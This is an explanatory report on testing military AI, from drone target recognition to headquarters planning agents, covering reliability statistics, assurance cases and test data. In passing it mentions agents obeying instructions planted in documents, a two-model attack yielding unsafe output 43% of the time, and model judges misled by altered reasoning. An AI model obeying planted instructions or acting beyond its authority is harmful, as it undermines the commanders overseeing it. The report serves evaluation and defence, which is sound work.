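# Test ranges, synthetic data and red-teaming for military AI

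## How weapons are tested and why AI is harder to test

Test and evaluation means collecting evidence about how a military system behaves and judging that evidence against stated criteria. Armed forces test a weapon before they buy it in quantity and again after they change it. The practice developed around aircraft, missiles and vehicles, whose behaviour follows from physics and from a design that engineers wrote down. Militaries now also field artificial intelligence (AI), including software that picks out vehicles in a drone's video feed, tools that propose targets, and assistants that draft plans for a command staff. No country appears to have a standard national method for testing such systems. Most of the public record on the subject is American.

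### Developmental and operational testing

During design, contractors and government engineers run developmental tests to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary military users try to carry out the mission with the system under realistic conditions. Under the US statute, which the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) reproduces, operational testing determines whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users".

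The board, a panel that advises the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025), describes developmental testing as verification and operational testing as validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it does what people wanted it for. A weapon can pass the first and fail the second. The board says one common cause is delay. Planners fix the requirements early, the adversary changes in the years that follow, and the finished weapon meets requirements written for a threat that no longer exists. A third kind, live-fire testing, checks what happens when munitions hit the system, or when the system's own munitions hit a target.

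Weapons testing has traditionally followed a strict order. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes two phases for aircraft that do not overlap, developmental testing followed by operational testing. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. An aircraft that passes both goes to the field. Some years later the service may declare "full operational capability". Testing then ends, so the process suits AI poorly.

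### What a live range provides

Much weapons testing takes place on a live range, a physical area with instruments, safety rules and simulated threats where testers run real equipment. The first requirement for a range is space. A laser weapon, for example, can hit things well beyond its target, so testers fire it in controlled areas with little traffic. The Defense Science Board notes that growing numbers of satellites and aircraft make such areas harder to guarantee.

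Instruments record what the weapon did and under what conditions. The board wants ranges to log turbulence and airborne particles routinely, because both change how a laser beam travels and a result is hard to interpret without those measurements. Ranges also use stand-ins for the enemy, such as target vehicles, decoys and radio emitters, which limit what a test can establish. The damage from a microwave weapon depends partly on the target's shape and materials, so an unrealistic target gives a poor result however good the instruments are. Similarly, a plywood tank is a fair stand-in for testing AI that works from images only if the software responds to plywood as it would to steel.

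Finally, safety control is the authority and the means to stop a test. On missile ranges, this includes flight termination, which destroys a missile that goes off course.

### Who does the testing in the United States

Contractors test their own products first, and then each military service tests them through its own test organisations. The Air Force set up its Test Center in 1951 because it wanted consistent methods and fewer crashes. According to the National Academies, the center's wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies more than 1,900 test missions a year, while its wing at Eglin tests air-delivered weapons and command-and-control systems. Separate organisations within the services run the operational tests.

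Two Pentagon offices supervise weapons testing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets policy for developmental testing, and a centre under that official oversees spending on the Major Range and Test Facility Base, the core group of US test ranges. The operational test office, led by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, approves operational test plans for major programmes and reports on the results independently of the people who run those programmes. Congress created the office in 1983 because, according to CBS News, it feared that the Pentagon had no clear and independent view of how weapons performed in real conditions.

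That office is now much smaller. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to drop every function the law does not require and to cut civilian staff. It lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, studied the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and asked whether lawmakers should specify which programmes beyond the largest ones the office must cover. Coverage is thinnest among fast-track programmes. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office was watching 15 of roughly 110 of them in February 2026. By August 2026 the office had also taken all its public reports off its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public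 weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

### Two test articles

Testers use the term "test article" for the exact component, system or group of systems being tested, in a stated version and configuration. Two invented test articles will serve as running examples.

The first is a target-recognition model on a small drone. The model draws a box around each object it detects in the camera's video frames and attaches a label, such as "tank" or "bus", with a confidence score. An operator looks at the boxes and decides what to do.

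The second is a planning agent in a headquarters. An agent is an AI model with tools and memory that let it pursue a goal over many steps. A staff officer asks it for three ways to get a brigade across a river by Thursday. The agent searches intelligence reports, queries a logistics database, looks up the load limits of bridges and drafts the options. This might take twenty steps, and the officer sees only the last one.

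### What changes with AI

Machine learning makes AI hard to test. Programs whose rules people wrote by hand are easier, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets them aside as "just software". In machine learning, developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong answers, and the model learns a procedure that no one wrote. That procedure is stored in the model's parameters, which can number in the hundreds of millions for a vision model and in the billions for a language model. Individual parameters generally have no plain meaning, so a tester can't read the code to find out why the drone's model classified a bus as a tank, and part of the answer may lie in the training images.

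Learned behaviour also makes it harder to infer how a system will perform between tested conditions, as testers of physical systems routinely do. A pilot who has flown an aircraft safely at 300 and 400 knots has good reason to trust it at 350, because the aerodynamics change smoothly over most of its range. For a recognition model, results from similar cases are weaker evidence. The guidebook lists sensitivity to small input changes among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A model may detect a truck under netting at noon but miss the same truck at dusk with mud on its side, and testers have no equation for predicting where between those conditions it will stop working.

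Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. If ten conditions matter (altitude, camera angle, light, weather, camouflage and so on) and each has five settings, there are nearly ten million combinations, and those cover only the conditions somebody thought of. The National Academies consider it certain that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

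Military AI is also harder to test because its software keeps changing, though how much this matters depends on the job. The Defense Science Board distinguishes three cases by the time available for an update. Software that recognises major combat vehicles seldom needs one because tanks and sensors change slowly, and the board considers present test methods, with human testers checking each version, generally adequate. Equipment for suppressing roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours, so automated tests have to do most of the checking while a person reviews the results. Electronic warfare systems that adapt during an engagement leave no time for a human tester.

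The board's optimism about the first case is justified only while its premise holds. If the enemy welds cages onto its tanks or puts out good decoys, the drone's model moves into the second case. The National Academies are more pessimistic in general. They judge that the Air Force's two-phase process was never meant for AI and fails when applied to it, but they agree with the board that testing should continue after fielding. The planning agent's model changes fastest, because it is usually a commercial language model with its own release schedule, and the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release.

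Finally, performance depends partly on the user, which is why the law asks for typical military users in tests. The drone's model, unlike a rifle, gives the operator an assessment to accept or reject, and how often the operator accepts it matters as much as how often it is right. Tests of the software alone will miss cases like one the board describes, in which troops who do not believe a system is trustworthy use it without controls anyway because they have nothing better.

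### Model, agent and deployed system

"We tested the AI" can mean testing the model, the agent built around it, or the deployed system, which adds other agents, the human operators and the organisation they work in. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates these three levels. The basic drone has no agent level, because its model labels images and does not pursue a goal.

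| Level | Drone | Headquarters | A fault that can first appear here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Recognition model, scored on stored images | Language model, scored on set questions | A bus labelled as a tank; a false statement about a bridge |
| Agent | None | Model with search tools, memory and a loop that picks the next step | An out-of-date report, chosen at step three, that shapes every later step |
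| Deployed system | Model, camera, video link, airframe, operator | Several agents, staff officers, a commander | Video blurred by vibration; two sound plans that need the same bridge at the same hour |

A test result for a model may not hold for an agent built on it. If the planning agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent, it will complete a twenty-step task without error about 82 times in 100 (0.99 to the power of 20). That figure is unreliable because the errors are not independent. Each output becomes the next input, so an early mistake can spread, or a later check can catch it. Neither effect shows up when testers score the model on single questions.

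A tester can decide which images to show the drone's model, but the planning agent also picks its own sources, and it may pick different ones in operation than it did in testing. Richard and colleagues argue that this weakens a condition on which established test methods rely. Those methods require the space of behaviour to have good enough boundaries for a sample to represent the whole, though they don't require a list of every possible behaviour. Memory adds another difficulty, because an agent that remembers last week's work is no longer quite the system that passed its test last week, even if nobody has installed an update.

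Some faults in a deployed system come from how its parts interact. Two headquarters can each run an AI agent that produces a valid plan, and the two plans can still conflict. Agents that hand work to one another also act quickly, so people have less time to notice a failure before it affects the commander's understanding of the battle.

A system can also perform better than its model's test score suggests. A recognition model that misses a truck in one frame out of five may work well on a drone that watches the truck for a minute. The model's score alone, whether good or bad, therefore does not show whether the system works.

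### Agent Network

The headquarters example has a real counterpart. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that, in the words of MeriTalk, will support "operational planning, predictive targeting, and decision-making workflows" under human supervision. The official release, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. It states that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. (In November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, a change of name but not of mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office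 the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).)

One of the two contractors named in the release is Palantir, whose earlier work underpins the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI tool for targeting and battle management. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so agents built on the same foundation could reach many staffs quickly. Maven's history gives reason for caution, because the National Academies cite Project Maven as a case where the Air Force added AI to a major programme after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process.

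The release promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but it does not specify measures, pass marks or who will run the tests. Such omissions are normal in a press release, but they make the promise impossible to check. Richard and colleagues start from this problem and argue that such a commitment needs an assurance case, a set of claims linked to evidence by an argument. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme described tracking every agent's performance as a major challenge.

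### What a standard national range could mean

People who call for a standard national test range for military AI may mean quite different things. The most modest proposal is common measures, where every service uses the same definitions to report, say, the share of real tanks its drones find and the number of false alarms per hour. A more ambitious proposal is common tools. Two laboratories can agree on a measure and still get different numbers because one counts a box that covers half the tank as a hit and the other does not. A shared test harness, software that connects any system to a fixed set of tests and records the results in one format, removes that kind of disagreement.

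The United States already has a national system of shared test sites, the Major Range and Test Facility Base, but it has not produced common practice in testing AI. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating and sustaining AI. Written guidance does not ensure common practice either, because Pentagon test guidance is generally optional, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) points out, and only policy is binding on programmes.

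The most ambitious meaning is a single body whose results everyone accepts, so the Army could field a drone based on a test the Navy requested. "National" is just as vague and can describe a rule that binds every service, a facility that every service may use, or a test run by the government rather than the contractor.

A country can adopt these separately. Common measures need no new site, and a shared site can operate without common measures, though its test results would not be comparable. Only accepting another body's results depends on an earlier step, because services are unlikely to do so unless they already agree on what the tests should measure. For the drone, common measures and a shared harness look achievable at modest cost, since scoring boxes on images is well understood. For the planning agent, even agreeing on common measures is hard, because two competent officers may disagree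 about which of three river crossings is best.

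## Turning a mission into claims a test can check

A mission such as "find enemy armour" or "help the staff plan" is too vague to pass or fail, so test designers have to turn it into claims that a test could prove wrong. These claims need to be clear enough for officers to agree on. Officers who disagree about the best river crossing, for example, will still agree that a plan is bad if it sends 60-tonne tanks over a bridge that can carry only 40 tonnes.

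Those claims go into an assurance case, which uses an argument to connect them to evidence. Richard and colleagues write that claims give no basis for confidence unless evidence supports them, and that data tied to no claim satisfies a process but doesn't help anyone decide. They add that a case with both can still fail if it doesn't explain why the test results should hold in the field. For the drone, that explanation might be that the test images came from the same camera, at the same heights, over similar ground and in the weather the unit expects. A tester can check whether each of those statements is true.

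Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) describe the usual order of work in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Testers identify the system's tasks, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points that allow conclusions across the conditions. *Trustworthy Autonomy* argues that the same steps apply to AI, but that the standard techniques for each step work less well for it.

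### The mission envelope

The tasks and conditions form a mission envelope, the stated limits within which an authority approves a system for use. Car makers have a similar idea, the operational design domain, which lists the roads, speeds and weather in which a self-driving feature should work. Testers sample scenarios from that domain and report how much of it they covered.

The drone's envelope might cover armoured vehicles in open farmland, by day, in dry weather or light rain, viewed from 100 to 400 metres up through the same camera the developers used for training. Night, snow and towns would be outside it. The planning agent's envelope needs more detail about what the agent is authorised to do. For example, the agent may draft options for one brigade and read four named databases, but it may not write to them or send anything outside the headquarters.

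Richard and colleagues doubt that the method will transfer easily from cars to command staffs. Road classes and weather are fairly easy to list in advance, but the conditions of a military operation are much harder to list and include an opponent. An enemy who learns that the drone works only by day will move at night. A narrow envelope is cheap to test, but units may also be tempted to go beyond it. It helps if the operator or the software can detect each limit, such as light level or altitude, so that leaving the envelope triggers a warning.

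### Claims and pass marks

Requirements often compare the machine with a person, for example by requiring it to detect targets "as well as humans". The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing advises against this wording. It could mean the best human or the average one, at peak or typical performance. Human scores also vary a great deal on the tasks that AI tends to take over. A better claim for the drone would be that, inside its envelope, the model finds at least 95% of tanks and raises no more than two false alarms per flight hour.

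Policy language is harder to turn into testable claims. Pentagon rules require that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but the guidebook says someone still has to restate this as a testable hypothesis. It also acknowledges that the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI lack well-established metrics. Some parts of those principles can still be tested. For example, the "governable" principle includes the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, so testers can time how long the planning agent keeps acting after an officer orders it to stop.

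Pass marks should come from the mission. If an operator can examine only two alarms an hour, a third goes unexamined or takes time from the others. Single combined scores hide such limits. The F1 score, a common example, averages precision (the share of alarms that are real targets) and recall (the share of real targets found) with equal weight. A model with 90% precision and 60% recall therefore gets the same F1 score as a model with the figures reversed, though most commanders would prefer one to the other. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not track operational performance (CNAS, 2025), which is a reason to revise the measures as trials proceed.

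Six properties cover most of what a tester would want to claim about the two running examples.

| Property | Drone's recognition model | Headquarters planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Share of real tanks found; false alarms per flight hour | Share of plans that officers judge workable; share that break a physical limit |
| Robustness | Drop in tanks found under netting, mud or blur | Drop in workable plans when a database fails or reports conflict |
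| Calibrated confidence | Share of boxes scored 90% that are correct | Share of facts marked "confirmed" that the sources support |
| Run-to-run variation | Labels that flicker between near-identical frames | Spread in quality and completion time over repeated runs |
| Safety | Civilian vehicles labelled as military | Attempts to act outside its authority |
| Security | Effort an attacker needs to hide a tank | Share of instructions planted in documents that the agent obeys |

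To check calibration, testers collect every box the model scored at about 90% and count how many are correct. If 900 in 1,000 are, the model is well calibrated at that level. Only tests with people can show whether operators pay attention to the score.

To measure run-to-run variation, testers fix the model version, the tools and the starting memory, then give the agent the same task many times. An average over those runs can mislead. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth averages 90%, as does an agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task. Testers can put the first agent's failed task outside the envelope, but they can't exclude the second agent's failures, because nobody knows which run will fail. Run-to-run variation also hides small gains. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent schemes for coordinating agents, in which seven reported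 effects smaller than the difference between identical runs.

More runs do not make up for having too few tasks. Asking thirty questions ten times produces 300 answers but still tests only thirty questions. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and warns that the two can differ meaningfully. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment Princeton researchers sent to the institute, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models and calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient". Its findings are preliminary, but they agree with field reports of agents doing worse in use than on benchmarks.

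Safety needs its own measures because an average can hide a rare disaster. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on. One is that test plans should list the catastrophic errors that could occur and describe how operators would prevent, detect and remedy them. For security, Porter and colleagues suggest comparing how fast an adversary can find a new way to exploit the system with how fast the system's owners can counter it.

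### Rare targets and false alarms

How far an operator should believe a detector's alarm depends on both the detector's error rates and how common targets are. Suppose the drone's model checks 100,000 objects and flags 95% of the tanks and 1% of everything else.

| | Half are tanks | One in 1,000 is a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 50,000 | 100 |
| Tanks flagged | 47,500 | 95 |
| Other objects flagged | 500 | 999 |
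| Precision | 99.0% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 99.0% |

The model is the same in both columns, but in the second more than nine in ten alarms are false. Accuracy, the share of all objects handled correctly, is still higher there because the model correctly ignores so many tractors. A model that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99.9%. The Pentagon guidebook gives a similar example of a program that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be "99.99999 percent accurate but useless".

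Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of targets than the field does, because developers collected images of tanks. Precision measured on such a set is therefore too high. Testers can correct it by recalculating with the field proportion, provided the non-targets in the test resemble the buses and farm machinery the drone will meet. The correction can be large. Suppose a model has 95% recall and wrongly flags one non-target in 100. To reach 90% precision where one object in 1,000 is a tank, it would have to keep the same recall while flagging only about one non-target in 9,500.

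Confidence scores go wrong for the same reason. If a score of 90% is correct where half the objects are tanks, the same evidence justifies a score of only about 0.9% where one object in 1,000 is a tank. An operator who sees "tank, 90%" on the screen cannot tell that the score is wrong for the setting.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the claim is that the model handles at least 99% of encounters correctly, and that testers will accept it only if they see no failures. Call the claimed reliability R. If each trial succeeds with probability R and the trials are independent, n trials in a row all succeed with probability R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A system worse than R has an even smaller chance of a clean record. Testers choose the largest risk α they will run of passing a system that falls short, which is 5% for a test at 95% confidence. They then need Rⁿ ≤ α. Taking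 logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(R) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(R)

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the calculation is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9% reliability, it needs 2,995. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the tolerable failure rate, so each extra nine requires about ten times as many. Raising the confidence adds fewer trials. Going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the 299 to 459, which agrees with *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023). Confidence of 95% means that a system below the required reliability would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement.

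A zero-failure test often rejects systems that meet the requirement. A system whose true reliability is 99.5% meets the 99% claim but would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Even a 99.9% reliable system would fail the test about one time in four. Testers can allow one failure if they run 473 trials. They can also estimate the failure rate directly, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes, and check whether the whole margin of error lies below the limit. With a limit of 1% and a true rate near 0.5%, the paper's formula gives about 770 trials. That figure is rough because testers would expect only about four failures in that many trials.

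Evidence from before the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gives an example in which one failure is allowed. A conventional plan needs 7,780 miles and still has a 58% chance of rejecting a good system. A Bayesian plan, which combines earlier results with new ones, needs 2,940 miles and cuts that chance to 5%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious form of the Bayesian approach for self-driving cars, in which the tester assumes beforehand only a stated probability that the failure rate is below some bound. The shorter test is only as reliable as the earlier evidence, which may not apply to a retrained model.

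These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and drawn from the real conditions of use. Consecutive video frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames are ten seconds of footage, probably of one tank, and if the model recognises the tank in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next. A sensible trial is a separate encounter with a different vehicle at a different place and time, so running 2,995 trials is expensive.

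The second condition fails when testers use whatever range is convenient, because a clean record in the desert supports a claim only about the desert. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* therefore gives each operating condition a probability and draws test cases at random from the resulting distribution. Random sampling also accounts for differences in difficulty between cases, but only in the overall reliability figure. If a tenth of encounters happen at dusk, 299 trials include about 30 at dusk, and 30 clean trials support a reliability of only about 90% there. No sampling plan accounts for an enemy who deliberately chooses to operate at dusk, so testers also need red teams.

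Less obviously, the system must stay the same throughout the test, the judges must recognise failures, and developers must not have seen the test images. The alarm threshold should also be set beforehand. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, show the appeal of setting it afterwards, using software that checks ages at shop tills. They set the threshold just high enough to catch every minor in the test, then count the adults it lets through without a manual check. In a simulation, 82% of adults got through when the test had 60 minors. With 600 minors, a single outlier pushed the threshold up and the figure fell to 71%. A drone version would set the threshold so that the model never calls an ambulance in the test a tank, then report how many tanks it still finds. This shows how many tanks the model misses as a result of that caution,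 but Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make the system look more reliable than it is.

### Judging an agent's whole run

The planning agent should be judged on whole tasks, because independent steps that are each 99% reliable give only an 82% chance of completing a twenty-step task. To finish 99% of twenty-step tasks without error, the agent would have to get 99.95% of steps right. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 5,962 step tests without a failure. Running 299 whole tasks without a failure would show the same thing in 5,980 steps. Testing the steps separately therefore saves almost no effort, and it assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which an agent's steps do not.

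Testers need the full record of what the agent read, which tools it used and in what order, as well as the final plan. The plan can look fine even if the agent took a bridge's load limit from an old survey that happens to still be correct, or reserved fuel in the logistics database without permission. The same behavior might lead to a bad plan next time.

Fixed rules can check some of that record. "Look up the load limit before proposing the bridge" applies however the agent words its answer or reaches it, so software can check it across hundreds of runs. Deciding whether the agent gave enough weight to a doubtful intelligence report takes judgment, and developers increasingly give that job to a second language model. Richard and colleagues collect discouraging evidence about these judges. In the first set of agent records that experts had marked for comparison, no judge did well across all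 task types. Rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges are better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification, so officers still have to read the transcripts in the most important cases.

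### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

In their August 2026 review, Richard and colleagues examined how far this problem extends through established practice. They screened 26 documents, mostly from defence ministries and test agencies in the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. Each practice had to be a distinct activity, described well enough to show what it examined, when, and against what criterion. They then worked out what each method assumes about the system under test, and supplemented this analysis with about a dozen interviews. They identified eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

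| What established tests assume | How the planning agent strains it |
|---|---|
| A few samples can represent each class of behaviour | Two "unit moves" look alike, but one relocates a repair unit and the other leaves the main attack unscreened |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses what to read |
| The set of connected tools stays fixed | Staff add a database or a helper agent after approval |
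| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | An early difference carries through every later step |
| Results hold until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour under the same version number |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Tested parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other text that no specification covers |
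| An operator can supervise | Proposals arrive faster than officers can examine them |

The sixth assumption, about goals, is especially hard to test. An agent may correctly change its priorities in response to new intelligence, or wrongly change them because it misread the commander's intent. The two can produce identical output, and there is no agreed measure for telling them apart.

Richard and colleagues think the record cannot support a broad claim such as "the system is reliable", but that it could support ten narrower ones if the methods mature. Three concern what the agent may do: it has a bounded role, testers can recognise when it reached a good answer by a bad path, and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen. Three concern change: testers can tell a real shift in behaviour from noise, trace it to a cause, and get a correction in time to everything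 that depended on the error. The other four apply to teams of agents: testers have fresh evidence for the team as a whole, can inspect the agents' messages, can trace failures, and can detect behaviour that no single agent shows alone. Some of the evidence for these claims can only come from use in service, and all of it can go out of date.

The software check looks the most useful for the headquarters because it does not depend on predicting what the agent will do. A gate that blocks every attempt to write to the logistics database works no matter what led the agent to try. But the check covers only requirements that someone can write as a rule, such as "stay under the load limit", which leaves out instructions like "serve the commander's intent".

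The review rests on public documents, so it may miss classified programmes that have already solved some of these problems, as well as informal practice on test ranges, which rarely gets written down. Richard and colleagues drew their interviewees from their own contacts. More importantly, they inferred most of the strain from the properties of agents and ran no tests, and many of the remedies they list are untried in command work. They propose no claims for supervision. Parts of the argument do have measured support. In an experiment they cite, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, though each model alone had complied less than 3% of the time. This shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, though the setting was quite unlike a brigade staff. The list is best used as a set of questions for a test plan, since nobody yet knows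 how often each assumption fails in practice.

### Which legal duties convert into measures

US policy requires a legal review of new weapons, and the 2024 model practices recommend test requirements that make it possible to evaluate legal compliance. How much a test can show about compliance depends on which principle of the law of armed conflict is involved. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan 2025) distinguishes four principles: humanity, military necessity, distinction and proportionality.

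Distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, is the easiest to turn into a testable claim because many test cases have a right answer that people can establish beforehand. The claim might be that the drone's model labels no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military. Supporting it takes 2,995 encounters with civilian vehicles typical of the area, none of them mislabeled. Even a model that meets the claim could mislabel 50 vehicles in a district with 50,000, so the acceptable rate depends on the traffic and on what happens after a vehicle is labeled.

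This approach reaches its limit in Callahan's own example, in which a convoy of identical pickup trucks crosses a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Callahan would test the system on thousands of similarly ambiguous cases to reach "an extremely high degree of confidence". By the arithmetic above, a few thousand cases without an error can support a claim of about 99.9%, and only for that mix of cases. If nothing visible separates a farmer's truck from a fighter's, more images won't help. The useful measure is then how often the model leaves the truck unlabeled and refers it to a person.

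Proportionality prohibits an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, both are forecasts, and the law leaves the weighing to a commander's judgment, so testers have no correct answer to score against. Callahan accepts that a simple accuracy score won't work and proposes scenarios instead. A planning system might be given a command post beside a school, and testers could count how often it offers a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or a method without explosives. They would also check whether it advises against the strike when the harm would be excessive, but that score would measure agreement with whichever officers and lawyers wrote the scenario.

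Testers can measure the facts that go into the judgment, such as how closely the system's damage estimates match actual blasts. They can also check consistency by keeping the facts the same and changing the names. The Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, Callahan's employer, built a benchmark of foreign-policy scenarios. Language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. Scale AI has a commercial interest in more testing, and some of the difference may reflect real differences between the countries. Still, a legal reviewer could use such a result without first deciding which recommendation was correct.

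## Collecting and generating the test data

Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and every trial needs an input and a correct answer to score against. Testing the drone requires video of vehicles whose identity and position the testers know. Testing the planning agent requires a full staff problem, with maps, reports and databases, in which the testers know which bridges will hold. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists data collection and curation among the shortcomings of the Air Force's AI testing, along with the virtual environments that produce simulated data.

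### Recording and labelling

A clip is useful for testing only if testers know the conditions in which it was filmed, so the drone should log its height, camera angle, position and time with every frame. On a range, testers can place the vehicles themselves and fit them with satellite trackers, so they know which vehicles are in the footage and where. The Air Force's 46th Test Squadron supplies this kind of "truth data" for physical objects, one of its members told a 2022 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023).

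Combat footage can be far more plentiful, but it is harder to label because nobody can cross the front line to check whether a blurred shape was a tank or a decoy. Collections that start from what operators noticed also leave out whatever they missed. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian defence ministry platform, holds more than 5 million annotated frames, mainly from the country's DELTA battle-management system. The ministry has said that systems trained on this data help identify about 70% of enemy targets, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). Calculating that percentage requires a count of the targets that went unidentified.

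Labelling usually means drawing a box around each object and naming it. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026), one person drew the boxes on a set of drone images of road debris, and a second checked for wrong categories, missed objects and badly placed edges. Labels that failed the check went back for correction. Some errors will still remain, and they limit what a test can show. If one label in 100 is wrong, a flawless model will score about 99%, and adding more images labelled the same way won't support a claim of 99.9%.

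Testers can find bad labels quickly by rechecking the images where the model's output differs from the label. If they recheck only those images, they will bias the result, because their corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it. They will miss the mistakes that the labeller and the model share, so they should also recheck a random sample of the images where the output matches the label.

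### Splitting, sealing and retiring

Developers divide labelled data into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final score. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model before the final test. The most common cause in video is splitting the data frame by frame, which puts near-identical images of the same tank in both the training and test sets. Splitting by whole flights is safer, and splitting by place and date is safer still. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a briefing from the Pentagon's chief AI office, then called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), warns programmes that "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" and advises them to save some data for later.

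An independent tester needs a held-back test set of representative, labelled data that developers never see. The developer hands over the model, and the testers run it on this data and return a score. Jane Pinelis of the CDAO told the 2022 workshop that the office's testing began with this step, and that it made tools available to industry but did not share test data.

Scores can leak information too. If a company submits fifty versions of its model, each with a true recall of 95%, to a sealed test containing 300 tanks, and their errors are independent, the best version will score between 97% and 98% by luck. Versions of one model tend to miss the same tanks, which shrinks the effect, but testers should still limit the number of attempts.

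In July 2026, NIST (2026) opened a civilian version of this arrangement, a sequestered testbed. Data owners supply an unpublished dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores. The testbed started with three tests and results from one model. NIST eventually wants it to hold hundreds of tests and handle controlled but unclassified data. A military testbed could follow the same design, but this one is not meant for secret footage because even its planned scope is limited to unclassified data.

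Sealed data needs a version number and a log of who has handled it, partly to keep anyone from adding doctored images. When testers change the set, old and new scores are no longer comparable. Running the same model on both versions shows how much of a change in score comes from the data. Testers should retire images once developers have seen them or the enemy has changed its equipment.

The Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) dataset, which the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s, still heavily influences work on recognising targets in radar images, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). A high score on MSTAR is good evidence that a system can recognise the vehicles in the dataset as they were in the 1990s, but weak evidence that it can recognise a tank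 with a cage welded over its turret.

### The golden data set

Participants in a 2023 Pentagon workshop on testing proposed a "golden data set". It would belong to the government, represent the mission, stay hidden from developers, and be updated as missions changed. But images that represent the mission well enough for a test are also the best ones to train on, so developers who can't have them will build a worse model. If testers hand them over, they will no longer know how good the model is.

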